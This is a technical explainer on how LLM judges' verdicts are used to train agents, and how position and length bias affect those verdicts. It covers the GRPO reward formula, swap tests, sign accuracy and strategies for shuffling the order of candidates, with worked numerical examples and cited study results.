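# Using LLM judges to train agents: position bias, length bias and sign accuracy

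## How agents are trained on an LLM judge's verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare another model's outputs. Developers use these judges to evaluate chatbots and, increasingly, to train agents. In training, the judge's verdicts determine which behaviour is reinforced. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that solves multi-step tasks by combining a prompt, tool calls and control logic. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. For a travel-planning agent, it includes the agent's reasoning about the request, the train search and its results, the hotel search and the final itinerary.

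Some tasks don't need an LLM judge because a program can check the result. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used rules like these to set rewards for reasoning tasks. A program can't check an itinerary this way, because many itineraries are acceptable and the better ones balance cost against time and comfort. Human experts could grade itineraries, but they are slow and expensive, and training needs many grades. DeepSeek-R1, for example, generated 8,192 outputs in each round of sampling.

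The case for using LLMs as judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Those answers came from different chatbots, whereas a training run mostly compares one agent's attempts at one task. These attempts tend to resemble each other, which makes them harder to judge.

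### Three formats for a verdict

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one candidate at a time, using a scale, a checklist of requirements or deductions for flaws. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, identify a typical risk of each method: scores on a scale saturate, checklists yield sparse signals and deductions can punish too much. Saturation is a serious problem for agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, observed that pointwise scores for attempts at the same open-ended task bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When the judge scored the same attempts repeatedly, its scores varied about as much between rounds as between attempts.

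In paired comparison, the judge sees two candidates in one prompt. It names the better one or declares a tie, or, as in ArenaRL, scores both. The judge no longer has to apply the same absolute standard in every call, but comparing every pair in a group of n attempts takes n(n−1)/2 calls, which is 6 for a group of four and 120 for a group of sixteen.

A judge can also rank a whole group of trajectories in one prompt, so a single call covers every pair in the group. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, call this format list-wise. OpenPipe's *RULER*, for example, is a ready-made reward function in which an LLM judge ranks several agent trajectories against each other without labelled data.

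In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested pointwise scoring, group ranking and paired comparison with the same two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judges evaluated text descriptions of what a simulated lunar lander did next, and the simulator's reward determined which description was better. With ties counted as half right, pointwise scores picked the better candidate 57% of the time for Flash-Lite and 55% for Flash. The figures were 64% and 66% for group ranking, and 65% and 66% for paired comparison, though on a smaller set of pairs. About half of the pointwise pairs were ties because the judges gave many descriptions the same few scores. Flash, for example, gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and another 274 a 0. When two candidates were nearly equal, every format was close to chance. Accuracy was low overall partly because the simulator withheld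 its landing bonus from landers that stood still with their engines firing slightly, a rule that the judges' instructions did not mention.

### Where the verdict enters training

**As a reward.** Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the model attempt the same task several times. A judge, or any other source of reward, gives each attempt a number. The training code then turns the rewards r₁ … r_G of the group into advantages:

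Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much an attempt's probability can change in one update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. In the basic version, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, so a sensible tool call in an attempt with a negative advantage also becomes less likely.

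Paired verdicts need one more step before they fit the formula. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained tool-using agents to carry out safe tasks and refuse harmful ones, with groups of four attempts. Their judge compared each of the six pairs once, in random order. An attempt earned 1 point for a win, half a point for a tie and nothing for a loss, for a total between 0 and 3. Six comparisons always hand out six points, so the mean of this part of the reward is always 1.5, and an attempt comes out ahead if it collects more than half of the points open to it. (The full reward also included a bonus for correct format and a penalty for long turns.)

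A ranking can be converted into rewards just as easily. *ArenaFlow* (2026) gives the best of N attempts a reward of 1, the worst 0, and the others equally spaced rewards in between, then applies the same kind of normalisation. In a group of four, the rewards before normalisation are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Training then makes the top two attempts more likely and the bottom two less likely, whether all four were good or all four were poor. The rewards are also the same however much better the judge thought the winner was.

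An LLM judge's verdicts can be used to choose training examples. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimization (DPO), the common method, adjusts the model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled preference data from whole trajectories of financial tool use and trained two Qwen-3 models on it with DPO, after ordinary fine-tuning. The models' intermediate reasoning improved, but the quality of their final answers remained a bottleneck.

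The pairs can also be used to train a reward model, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained one for general helpfulness. They had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the two answers randomly labeled A and B. They averaged the four judgments, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, and made sure that chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs. The random labels and matched lengths were meant to keep the judge's biases from passing into the reward model and then into the trained model.

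**As a gate.** An agent can also improve while its underlying model stays frozen. A program proposes a change to the agent's prompt, skill file or code, and a gate keeps or discards the change. Liu and colleagues call the current version the parent and the modified one the child. The usual gate rule is to accept the child if its reward exceeds the parent's:

accept if r(child) > r(parent)

In this setup, an LLM judge replaces the reward. It compares the outputs of parent and child on three training examples and picks the better output for each. The child passes if it wins at least as many verdicts as the parent, which means at least two of the three when there are no ties. A child that passes joins the pool from which the program draws later parents, so a mistaken acceptance can affect many later proposals. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) reports that a judge with too little ability on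 the task can do worse than a random rule at deciding which children to accept.

### Why the direction counts for more than the score

Suppose a judge scores four attempts at the same task 5, 6, 7 and 8, and ranks them correctly. The table shows the advantages that the GRPO formula gives for these scores, with the standard deviation taken over the four scores. It also shows the advantages if the judge adds 2 to every score, and if it instead adds 3 to attempt A alone, perhaps because A is the longest.

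| Attempt | Score | Advantage | Score, all +2 | Advantage | Score, A +3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1.34 | 7 | −1.34 | 8 | +0.90 |
| B | 6 | −0.45 | 8 | −0.45 | 6 | −1.51 |
| C | 7 | +0.45 | 9 | +0.45 | 7 | −0.30 |
| D | 8 | +1.34 | 10 | +1.34 | 8 | +0.90 |

Adding two points to every score in a group doesn't affect training, because the mean also rises by two and GRPO subtracts the mean from each score. Multiplying every score by the same positive number has no effect either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes by the same factor. GRPO will therefore train the same agent even if the judge scores every attempt much too high by the same amount or uses a different scale.

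A was the worst attempt, but its bonus means that training now makes it more likely. The bonus also raised the mean from 6.5 to 7.25. That put C below the mean, so training now makes C less likely even though its score didn't change. An error in one score thus affects attempts that the judge scored correctly.

Even a small bonus can have this effect. If the four scores were 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, a bonus of 0.06 for A would produce exactly the advantages in the last column, because dividing by the standard deviation scales narrow and wide groups of scores to the same spread. This is why the bunched scores in ArenaRL are a problem. As an agent improves, its attempts become more alike, so the same small bias in the judge has a larger effect on the advantages.

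When a judge gives every attempt in a group the same score, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the judge on that group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore tracks the share of groups with uniform rewards as a measure of how much signal a judge provides. Uniform scores waste computation, but they don't push the agent in the wrong direction.

The other two uses of a verdict depend even more plainly on its direction. A gate that compares scores accepts a child that scores 0.51 when its parent scores 0.50, just as it accepts one that scores 0.90 when its parent scores 0.10. In DPO, a judge that gets the direction wrong swaps the labels, so the model trains towards the worse answer.

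The size of reward differences still matters when an agent's rare failures are severe, so getting the direction right on most pairs is not enough. In Yu's counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 0, while another gives 1 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. The second action wins 90% of the comparisons, so a learner that receives only the winner of each comparison will move towards it, even if the judge is flawless. GRPO with its usual normalisation also moved towards it in all 20 of Yu's test runs.

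### Terms for the biases and for direction

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues show a case in which GPT-4 called GPT-3.5's answer more detailed and superior when it came first, but preferred the other answer when they swapped the two.

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer (or shorter) candidates beyond what their quality warrants. The bias is usually towards longer candidates, though *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that one model, Claude Sonnet 4, leaned towards shorter ones. Judges may also favour text they wrote themselves (self-preference) or text with a certain layout (format bias). *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests format bias and six others.

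Checking whether such habits reverse a verdict requires two differences, the judge margin and the true gain. The judge margin is the judge's score for one candidate minus its score for the other, or a signed preference if the judge gives no scores. The true gain is the real difference in quality between the same two candidates, as measured by a trusted source such as a task check or human experts. That source's verdict is called the gold label.

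Sign consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same candidate after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the candidates, or when it is called again on the same input. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this measure position consistency when the change is a swap in order.

Sign accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge margin has the same sign as the true gain, under a stated rule for counting ties. Yu's percentages above are sign accuracies, with each tie counted as one half. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses the term for the agreement between the predicted and actual sign of a gain.

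A judge might score two itineraries for the same trip, giving the longer one 8 and the shorter one 7. The longer one's margin is +1, and it stays +1 when the order is swapped. An expert prefers the shorter itinerary because the longer one exceeds the traveller's budget, so the longer one's true gain is negative. This pair counts in favour of the judge's sign consistency but against its sign accuracy. A judge that always picked the longer text would be perfectly consistent under swapping, but its sign accuracy would be only the share of pairs in which the longer text was better.

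## Testing a judge for position bias

The swap test checks whether a judge favours one position in the prompt, and it doesn't require gold labels. A developer shows the judge the same two candidates twice, swapping their positions the second time, and checks whether it picks the same candidate both times. The test measures only whether the judge is consistent, not whether it is correct.

### The swap test step by step

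1. Collect pairs like the ones training will produce. For GRPO, these are two attempts by the same agent at the same task. For a gate, they are the outputs of a parent and its child.
2. Have the judge compare each pair in both orders, with the same prompt, temperature and answer options as in training. Then translate each verdict from a slot into a candidate, since "A is better" refers to a different candidate after the swap.
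3. Sort the pairs into three classes: the judge picked the same candidate twice, the first slot twice or the second slot twice.
4. Repeat some calls without changing the order. A judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, and this random variation also puts pairs into the two slot classes.

Choosing the pairs is the easiest step to get wrong. Pairs from two models of very different strength make a judge look more consistent than it will be in training. Pairs of identical answers are also no use for detecting position bias. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested always called identical answers a tie, but when the answers were only similar, most of the judges strongly favoured the one shown first.

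A test for position bias needs a rule for ties. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025; not the 2026 paper with the same main title) counts a tie in both orders as consistent. If the judge declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other, the paper counts the pair toward the slot that won. The test should also record how many calls failed. In one of the paper's tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a position consistency of 0.92, but 96% of its judgments had failed, so the figure is based on very few verdicts.

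The repeated calls should cover both orders. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) had three unnamed models judge pairs from five datasets, 12 times in each order. For at least 93% of the pairs in every dataset, the model gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders. Their explanation is that the verdict is stable when the candidate whose content the judge prefers is in the slot it favours, and varies when the other candidate is in that slot. Repeats in a single order can therefore miss much of the random variation.

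### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a judge on 100 pairs, showing it each pair once in each order. The judge picks the same candidate both times on 60 pairs, the first slot both times on 30 and the second slot both times on 10. When the developer repeats calls in the same order, 12% of the verdicts flip.

The judge's position consistency is 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. On the other 40 pairs, the judge picked the same slot in both orders, choosing the first slot on 30 pairs and the second on 10. A judge that favoured neither slot would produce a split at least this uneven in only about 1 in 450 tests.

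The 12% shows how much of the disagreement could be chance. For a judge without position bias, a swap is just another repeat, so about 12 of the 100 pairs would change winner, with roughly 6 in each slot class. The test found 40, so position bias accounts for very roughly 28 of them. The right comparison for the 60% is about 88%, not 100%, because that is the position consistency an unbiased judge with this much random variation would reach.

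Consistency alone doesn't reveal which slot the judge favours. The three judges below have the same position consistency:

| Judge | Same candidate twice | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Position consistency | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 20 points to the first slot |
| Balanced | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | none |
| Reversed | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 30 points to the second slot |

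If a gate's prompt always puts the parent first, the judge from the example will keep the parent on 30 of these pairs whichever version is better, so the gate will block improvements. The reversed judge has the same consistency of 60%, but it will accept the child on 35 of the pairs even when the parent is better, so its gate will let bad changes through.

Shi and colleagues measure the lean with a score called preference fairness. It runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, to +1, for one that always picks the second. Their formula weights the two slot counts before subtracting them, but the weights cancel, which leaves:

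preference fairness = (second-slot pairs − first-slot pairs) / all pairs

For the example, this is (10 − 30)/100 = −0.20. Their third measure, repetition stability, is the share of repeated calls on the same prompt that return the most common verdict, averaged over prompts.

A preference fairness near zero can also mislead, because leans in opposite directions cancel. Vardasbi and colleagues tested a model that favoured the first slot on 30.3% of pairs and the second on 32.6% in one dataset of chatbot answers. Its net lean was about 2 points, but it was consistent on 37.1% of pairs, where a pair counted as consistent only if all 24 verdicts agreed. A useful report of a swap test therefore gives all three counts and the repeat rate.

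### How large the bias is and which slot it favours

In 2023, tests commonly found that LLM judges favored the answer shown first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 picked the same answer in both orders on 65% of the pairs, whichever answer came first on 30%, and whichever came second on 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 23.8% and favored the first position on 75%. Part of its bias came from the assistants' labels rather than the answers' positions. Renaming the assistants in the prompt raised its consistency to 56.2%, and it then favored the second position more often than the first, by 28.7% to 11.2%.

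Shi and colleagues tested 15 later judges on two benchmarks, MT-Bench for chat and DevBench for software development. Each pair consisted of an answer from one of many models and a fixed baseline answer. On MT-Bench, position consistency ranged from 0.57 to 0.82, and 11 of the 15 judges favored the second slot, though some only slightly. The bias also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench, with a preference fairness of 0.01, but scored 0.22 on DevBench. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 0.30 on MT-Bench and −0.05 on DevBench. Claude 3 Haiku had the most lopsided result, with a consistency of 0.23 and a preference fairness of 0.75 on DevBench. These figures imply that it picked the second slot in both orders on about 76% of the pairs and the first slot in both orders on about 1%.

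More recent judges can favor one position just as strongly. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) ran a swap test on 1,000 pairs of news summaries at temperature 0, with a prompt that allowed the judge to answer only with a single letter. The paper's table gives each slot's share of the order-dependent pairs, those where the swap changed the verdict. The last column here converts the second slot's share to a share of all 1,000 pairs.

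| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Tie in one order only | Second slot, share of order-dependent pairs | Second slot, share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | 83% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | 48% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 87% | 79% |

How much two judges appear to differ in position bias can depend heavily on the denominator. Among order-dependent pairs, GPT-4o-mini favored the second slot in 83% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 87%. Among all pairs, though, Haiku picked the second slot in both orders about three times as often as GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also favored the second slot, but only slightly.

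Position bias persists with long outputs. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of paired creative texts and paired medical systematic reviews, averaging about 3,500 and 4,800 tokens respectively. Across eight judge configurations, the judge picked the same slot in both orders on 10.6% to 78.7% of the creative pairs and 21.1% to 55.6% of the review pairs. They don't report which slot the judges favoured or how often repeating a comparison in the same order changed the verdict. Judges that picked the same slot less often were not always more accurate. On creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest same-slot rate (10.6%) but agreed with the human preference 55.9% of the time, compared with 58.8% for Qwen3-Max, which had a same-slot rate of 43.0%.

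Across the two 2026 studies, GPT-4o-mini picked the same slot twice on 30% of the news-summary pairs, 49% of the systematic reviews and 79% of the creative texts. A published figure for a judge therefore can't replace a test with the developer's own prompt and tasks.

### How much is random variation

Chance usually explains only a small part of why capable judges change their verdicts when the answers are swapped. In tests on MT-Bench by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o had a repetition stability of 1.00, so it almost never changed its verdict when a prompt was repeated. But swapping the answers changed its verdict on 24% of pairs.

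*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) provides the cleanest repeat rates. It ran four judges ten times on the same prompts in the same order, at temperature 0. On average, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The flips were concentrated on a few comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was 4.9% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. This implies that its verdict changed on only about one comparison in eight.

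Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.13%, yet in *BayesJudge* it picked the second slot in both orders on 79% of the pairs. The tasks and prompts differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a judge can be highly repeatable and still depend heavily on order. Setting the temperature to 0 and checking that the verdicts repeat therefore doesn't test for position bias.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a higher figure, an average flip rate of 13.6%, with 28% of questions above 20%. Two small OpenAI models compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The order of the answers was random from trial to trial, so the figure mixes position bias with random variation and can't serve as the repeat rate in a swap test. Yagubyan also defines the rate differently from the worked example, as the share of verdicts that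 differ from a question's most common verdict. If that share is 14% and there are no ties, two fresh calls will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

### Order effects in group rankings and single scores

When a judge ranks a group in one prompt, the swap test becomes a set of rotations that puts each candidate in each position once. Shi and colleagues asked four judges to pick the best of three answers and counted a judge as consistent only if it chose the same winner in all three rotations. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 on pairs to 0.68 on groups of three, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Consistency should fall somewhat anyway, because three verdicts have to agree instead of two.

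Pointwise scoring has no other candidate to swap, but the prompt still contains lists, such as descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5 or several criteria to score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of these lists affects six open-weight judges. They arranged the five score options in ten different orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed the size of the bias.

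In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score also depended significantly on its place in the list. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were about half a point above their average when engagement came first, and a quarter of a point below when it came fourth. Moving a criterion from its lowest-scoring place to its highest-scoring one raised its score by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

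GRPO would cancel these shifts if they were the same for every attempt, but they appear to be uneven. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidates per prompt, first with the score options in one fixed order and then with scores averaged over the ten orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias on average, it changed on 21% to 38%. Some of these changes may be broken ties rather than reversals, because a fixed order at temperature 0 yields mostly whole-number scores, while averaging can separate tied candidates. To check a pointwise judge, a developer can rescore a sample of groups with the options and criteria in other orders and count how often the ranking within a group changes.

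### Why close pairs are most affected

The model behind *BayesJudge* makes the reason easy to see. It describes a judge's preference between candidates A and B by its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B:

log-odds with A first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds with B first = 2θ − 2β

θ is the judge's preference for A's content, and β is its preference for the first slot, which is negative if the judge favours the second. Adding the two lines and dividing by four gives θ, and subtracting them and dividing by four gives β. If the developer tests only one order, they see only the sum θ + β and can't tell a preference for A from a preference for A's slot.

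The more likely winner changes with the order whenever β is larger in magnitude than θ. For example, ignoring ties, a judge with β = 0.5 picks A on a clear pair (θ = 1) 95% of the time when A is first and 73% of the time when A is second. On a close pair (θ = 0.2), it picks A 80% of the time when A is first and 35% of the time when A is second. The same bias weakens the preference for A on the clear pair but reverses it on the close one. Using a single β per judge is a simplification, since Vardasbi and colleagues found biases in both directions within one dataset, but the argument holds for each pair separately.

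As this predicts, Shi and colleagues report that consistency rises with the quality gap between two candidates, while prompt length has little effect. But part of that relationship comes from how they measure the gap. They calculate it from the judge's own win rates and count every inconsistent pair as a tie, so a model can't show a large gap if the judge often decides its pairs by position.

Comparing their results with those of Zheng and colleagues avoids this problem, because the pairs differ by design. On two answers from the same model, GPT-4 was consistent 65% of the time and GPT-3.5 46%. On MT-Bench pairs from different models, GPT-4 was consistent 82% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70% in the later study. The model versions and answer options may account for some of the difference. Ayyagari ran a small swap test on two models of clearly unequal strength, and the overall winner was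 the same in both orders.

An agent's attempts become more alike as it improves, so a swap test on early attempts will probably overstate how consistent the judge will be later in training. Before training starts, a developer can run the current agent several times on each task and test the pairs that the judge scores equally or nearly so, which are the best available stand-in for later pairs.

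## Shuffling the order and comparing candidates in one prompt

Most developers who find position bias in a judge can't retrain it, but they can control the order in which it sees the candidates. How they assign that order determines whether the bias pushes training consistently in one direction or only makes the verdicts noisier.

### What a random order does to a biased verdict

The log-odds model behind *BayesJudge* also shows what shuffling can achieve. If d is the judge's preference for a new candidate's content and b is its preference for the favoured slot (2θ and 2β in the earlier notation), the log-odds of preferring the new candidate are d + b when it is in the favoured slot and d − b when it is in the other. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces this model to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver on order effects in paired comparisons.

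Suppose the new candidate is the one the judge slightly prefers in the close pair from the previous section, with d = 0.4 and b = 1. It wins 80% of the time in the favoured slot but only 35% in the unfavoured one. If the prompt always puts it in the unfavoured slot, it loses about two comparisons in three, and running more comparisons makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

If a coin toss decides the order, the judge picks the new candidate 58% of the time, the average of the two figures. This average always falls on the same side of one half as the judge's preference for the content. Write σ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x),

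½[σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)] − ½ = ½[σ(b + d) − σ(b − d)]

The right-hand side is positive whenever d is positive, however large b is. Shuffling therefore can't reverse a preference, but the preference that remains can be very small. The table shows the effect for d = 0.4. The last two columns give roughly how many independent calls, on pairs with the same d, are needed for the average verdict to favour the right candidate with 95% probability.

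| b | Picks it in the favoured slot | Picks it in the other slot | Average | Calls needed, random order | Calls needed, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 58% | 108 | 86 |
| 3 | 97% | 7% | 52% | 1,990 | 380 |

Shuffling the order turns a systematic error into noise, and the number of calls needed to average out that noise rises steeply with b. Showing every pair in both orders takes fewer calls than choosing the order at random for each call, because random choice may put one candidate in the favoured slot more often than the other.

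In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for how much sensitivity to quality a judge loses when its judgments are averaged over both orders, for candidates of nearly equal quality. Let D be how much more often the judge picks the first slot than the second when two answers are equally good. Averaging multiplies the judge's sensitivity by 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it keeps only 36% of its sensitivity. They checked the rule on 15 real judges, using separate prompts to estimate the bias and to measure the loss, and the measured losses were on average within about 3% of the prediction. They had to leave out one judge, a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama 70B, which chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs, too often for shuffling to recover a useful signal.

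Shuffling shrinks the signal, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't undo the loss because it magnifies the signal and the noise together. Yu proves that if the judge sometimes picks the first candidate regardless of content, and the order doesn't depend on what the agent did, the bias adds variance but doesn't change the direction of the expected update. In Yu's lunar lander simulation, position errors that flipped about a quarter of the labels lowered the final return only from 262 to 250, while independent random flips at the same rate lowered it to 70. The errors were simulated, and training could average them over thousands of comparisons.

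The condition about the order is easy to violate by accident. Attempts by the same agent are interchangeable, so listing them in the order they started does no systematic harm. But if the code runs attempts in parallel and stores them as they finish, the short ones tend to come first, and a judge that favours the first slot will train the agent to stop early.

### Choosing an order

The table compares the main options. For groups, the first three rows assume that the judge compares every pair.

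| Method | Calls for one pair | Calls for a group of 4 | Calls for a group of 16 | Ties | Learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per call | 1 | 6 | 120 | Only those the judge declares | Right direction on average, but noisy |
| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | 2 | 12 | 240 | Every pair that the order decides | Fewer verdicts, less noise from order |
| Both orders, probabilities or scores averaged | 2 | 12 | 240 | Few | Right direction, but weaker on biased judges |
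| One group ranking in random order | – | 1 | 1 | Few | Noisy, with errors shared across the group |
| Group ranking, all rotations and their reversals | – | 8 | 32 | Few | Balanced over slots and pairs |

One random order per call works well for reinforcement learning, because each update combines many groups and the noise from the ordering can cancel. A developer may also prefer to use the second call to judge another attempt instead of repeating the comparison in a different order. One random order is a poor choice for a gate, which may decide on three comparisons, too few for the noise to cancel.

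The most cautious rule is to count a comparison as a tie when the verdicts from the two orders disagree. This produces ties at least as often as swapping changes the winner. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot answers that contain advertisements, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31% of the time on average, and the most stable judge did so 24% of the time.

If the two calls are independent, verdicts that agree in both orders are as reliable as those of an unbiased judge under the same rule. The odds that the better candidate wins both calls, rather than loses both, are e^(d+b) × e^(d−b) = e^(2d), so b cancels. With d = 0.4, the better candidate wins 69% of the decided pairs at any b. The share of ties grows with b, from 48% at b = 0, where chance alone causes them, to 59% at b = 1 and 90% at b = 3. When every pair in a GRPO group ties, the group provides no training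 signal.

Ties can do more damage at a gate. Under the rule from the first section, a child passes if it wins at least as many of three verdicts (b = 3) as its parent. A child that is worse by 0.4 then passes about 82% of the time, mostly because all three examples end in ties. If the gate instead requires more wins than losses, a child that is better by 0.4 passes only about 18% of the time. A developer who adopts the tie rule should therefore also decide what the gate does when nearly every verdict is a tie. For example, it could collect more examples before accepting a child.

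If the judge only names a winner, averaging the two orders gives the same result as counting a disagreement as a tie, because each candidate gets half a point either way. Averaging helps when the judge also gives scores or when the developer can read the probabilities of its possible answers. In the example with b = 1, the new candidate's probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35 average to 0.58, so it wins. Using only the most likely answer in each order would produce a tie, because the two answers contradict each other.

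Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of combining a judge's results from both orders. They tested a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, and gave half credit for ties. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. The judge was often much surer in one order than in the other, and combining only the verdicts discards that information.

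A training run can also use the average as the reward. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, had a judge compare each new answer with a reference answer in both orders, and rewarded the new answer with its average probability of winning. An answer identical to the reference earns exactly 0.5, however strong the judge's position bias is. Before using the judge, they trained it on both orders of every pair and penalized it when its verdict depended on the order.

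When the judge ranks a whole group, rotating the list only partly corrects for position bias. The lists ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each candidate in each place once, but A still comes before B in three of the four. Adding the four reversed lists balances the order within each pair too. Exact balance may not be worth the effort, though. In the study of score options described in the previous section, Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders of the options with ten random ones and found no reliable difference in agreement with human ratings in 10 of 12 tests. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Lists of candidates may behave differently from lists of scores, but a few random orders are a sensible start.

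### One prompt or separate scores

Shuffling is needed only when the judge compares candidates in one prompt, because a judge that scores each candidate separately can't favour one for its position. Comparing both in one prompt lets the judge notice small differences and avoids the risk that it applies a stricter standard in one call than in another.

Yu's test of the formats, described in the first section, is stronger evidence than most because Yu fixed the criteria before running it. Paired comparison beat scoring by 8.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (95% interval 5.3 to 11.2) and by 9.9 points for Flash (6.2 to 13.6). Flash was better than Flash-Lite at ranking but worse at scoring.

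Much of that advantage comes from ties. About half of the scored pairs tied, compared with only 2.7% in Flash's rankings. When the scores differed, the difference had the correct sign about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, not far below the 65% and 66% for paired comparison. However, the pairs with different scores were probably easier than average.

A developer can reduce ties without comparing candidates. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, which lowered the rate of tied rewards in all eight training settings, but the trained models did better in only 10 of 16 matched comparisons. Wang, Zhang and Choi averaged all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely score. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench when scoring candidates separately from 72.2%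 to 79.3%, above its best result with paired comparison.

The results suggest that comparison helps mainly capable judges. GPT-4o reached 90.5% comparing answers and 88.0% scoring them separately, while the smaller judges often did better with separate scores.

Recent reinforcement learning systems have begun to combine scoring with comparison. *AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a model to reason about emotions in video. The judge sees all four attempts together and scores each from 1 to 10 relative to the others, which is meant to stop the scores from clustering or drifting. The model beat a comparable open model by 4.7 points on emotion questions, but its training also used two new rewards, so the gain can't be credited to the comparison alone.

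The main argument against comparing candidates in one prompt is that it draws the judge's attention to their most visible differences. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench and on adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human labels, in per cent.

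| Judge | Ordinary, separate | Ordinary, paired | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, paired | Adversarial, PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
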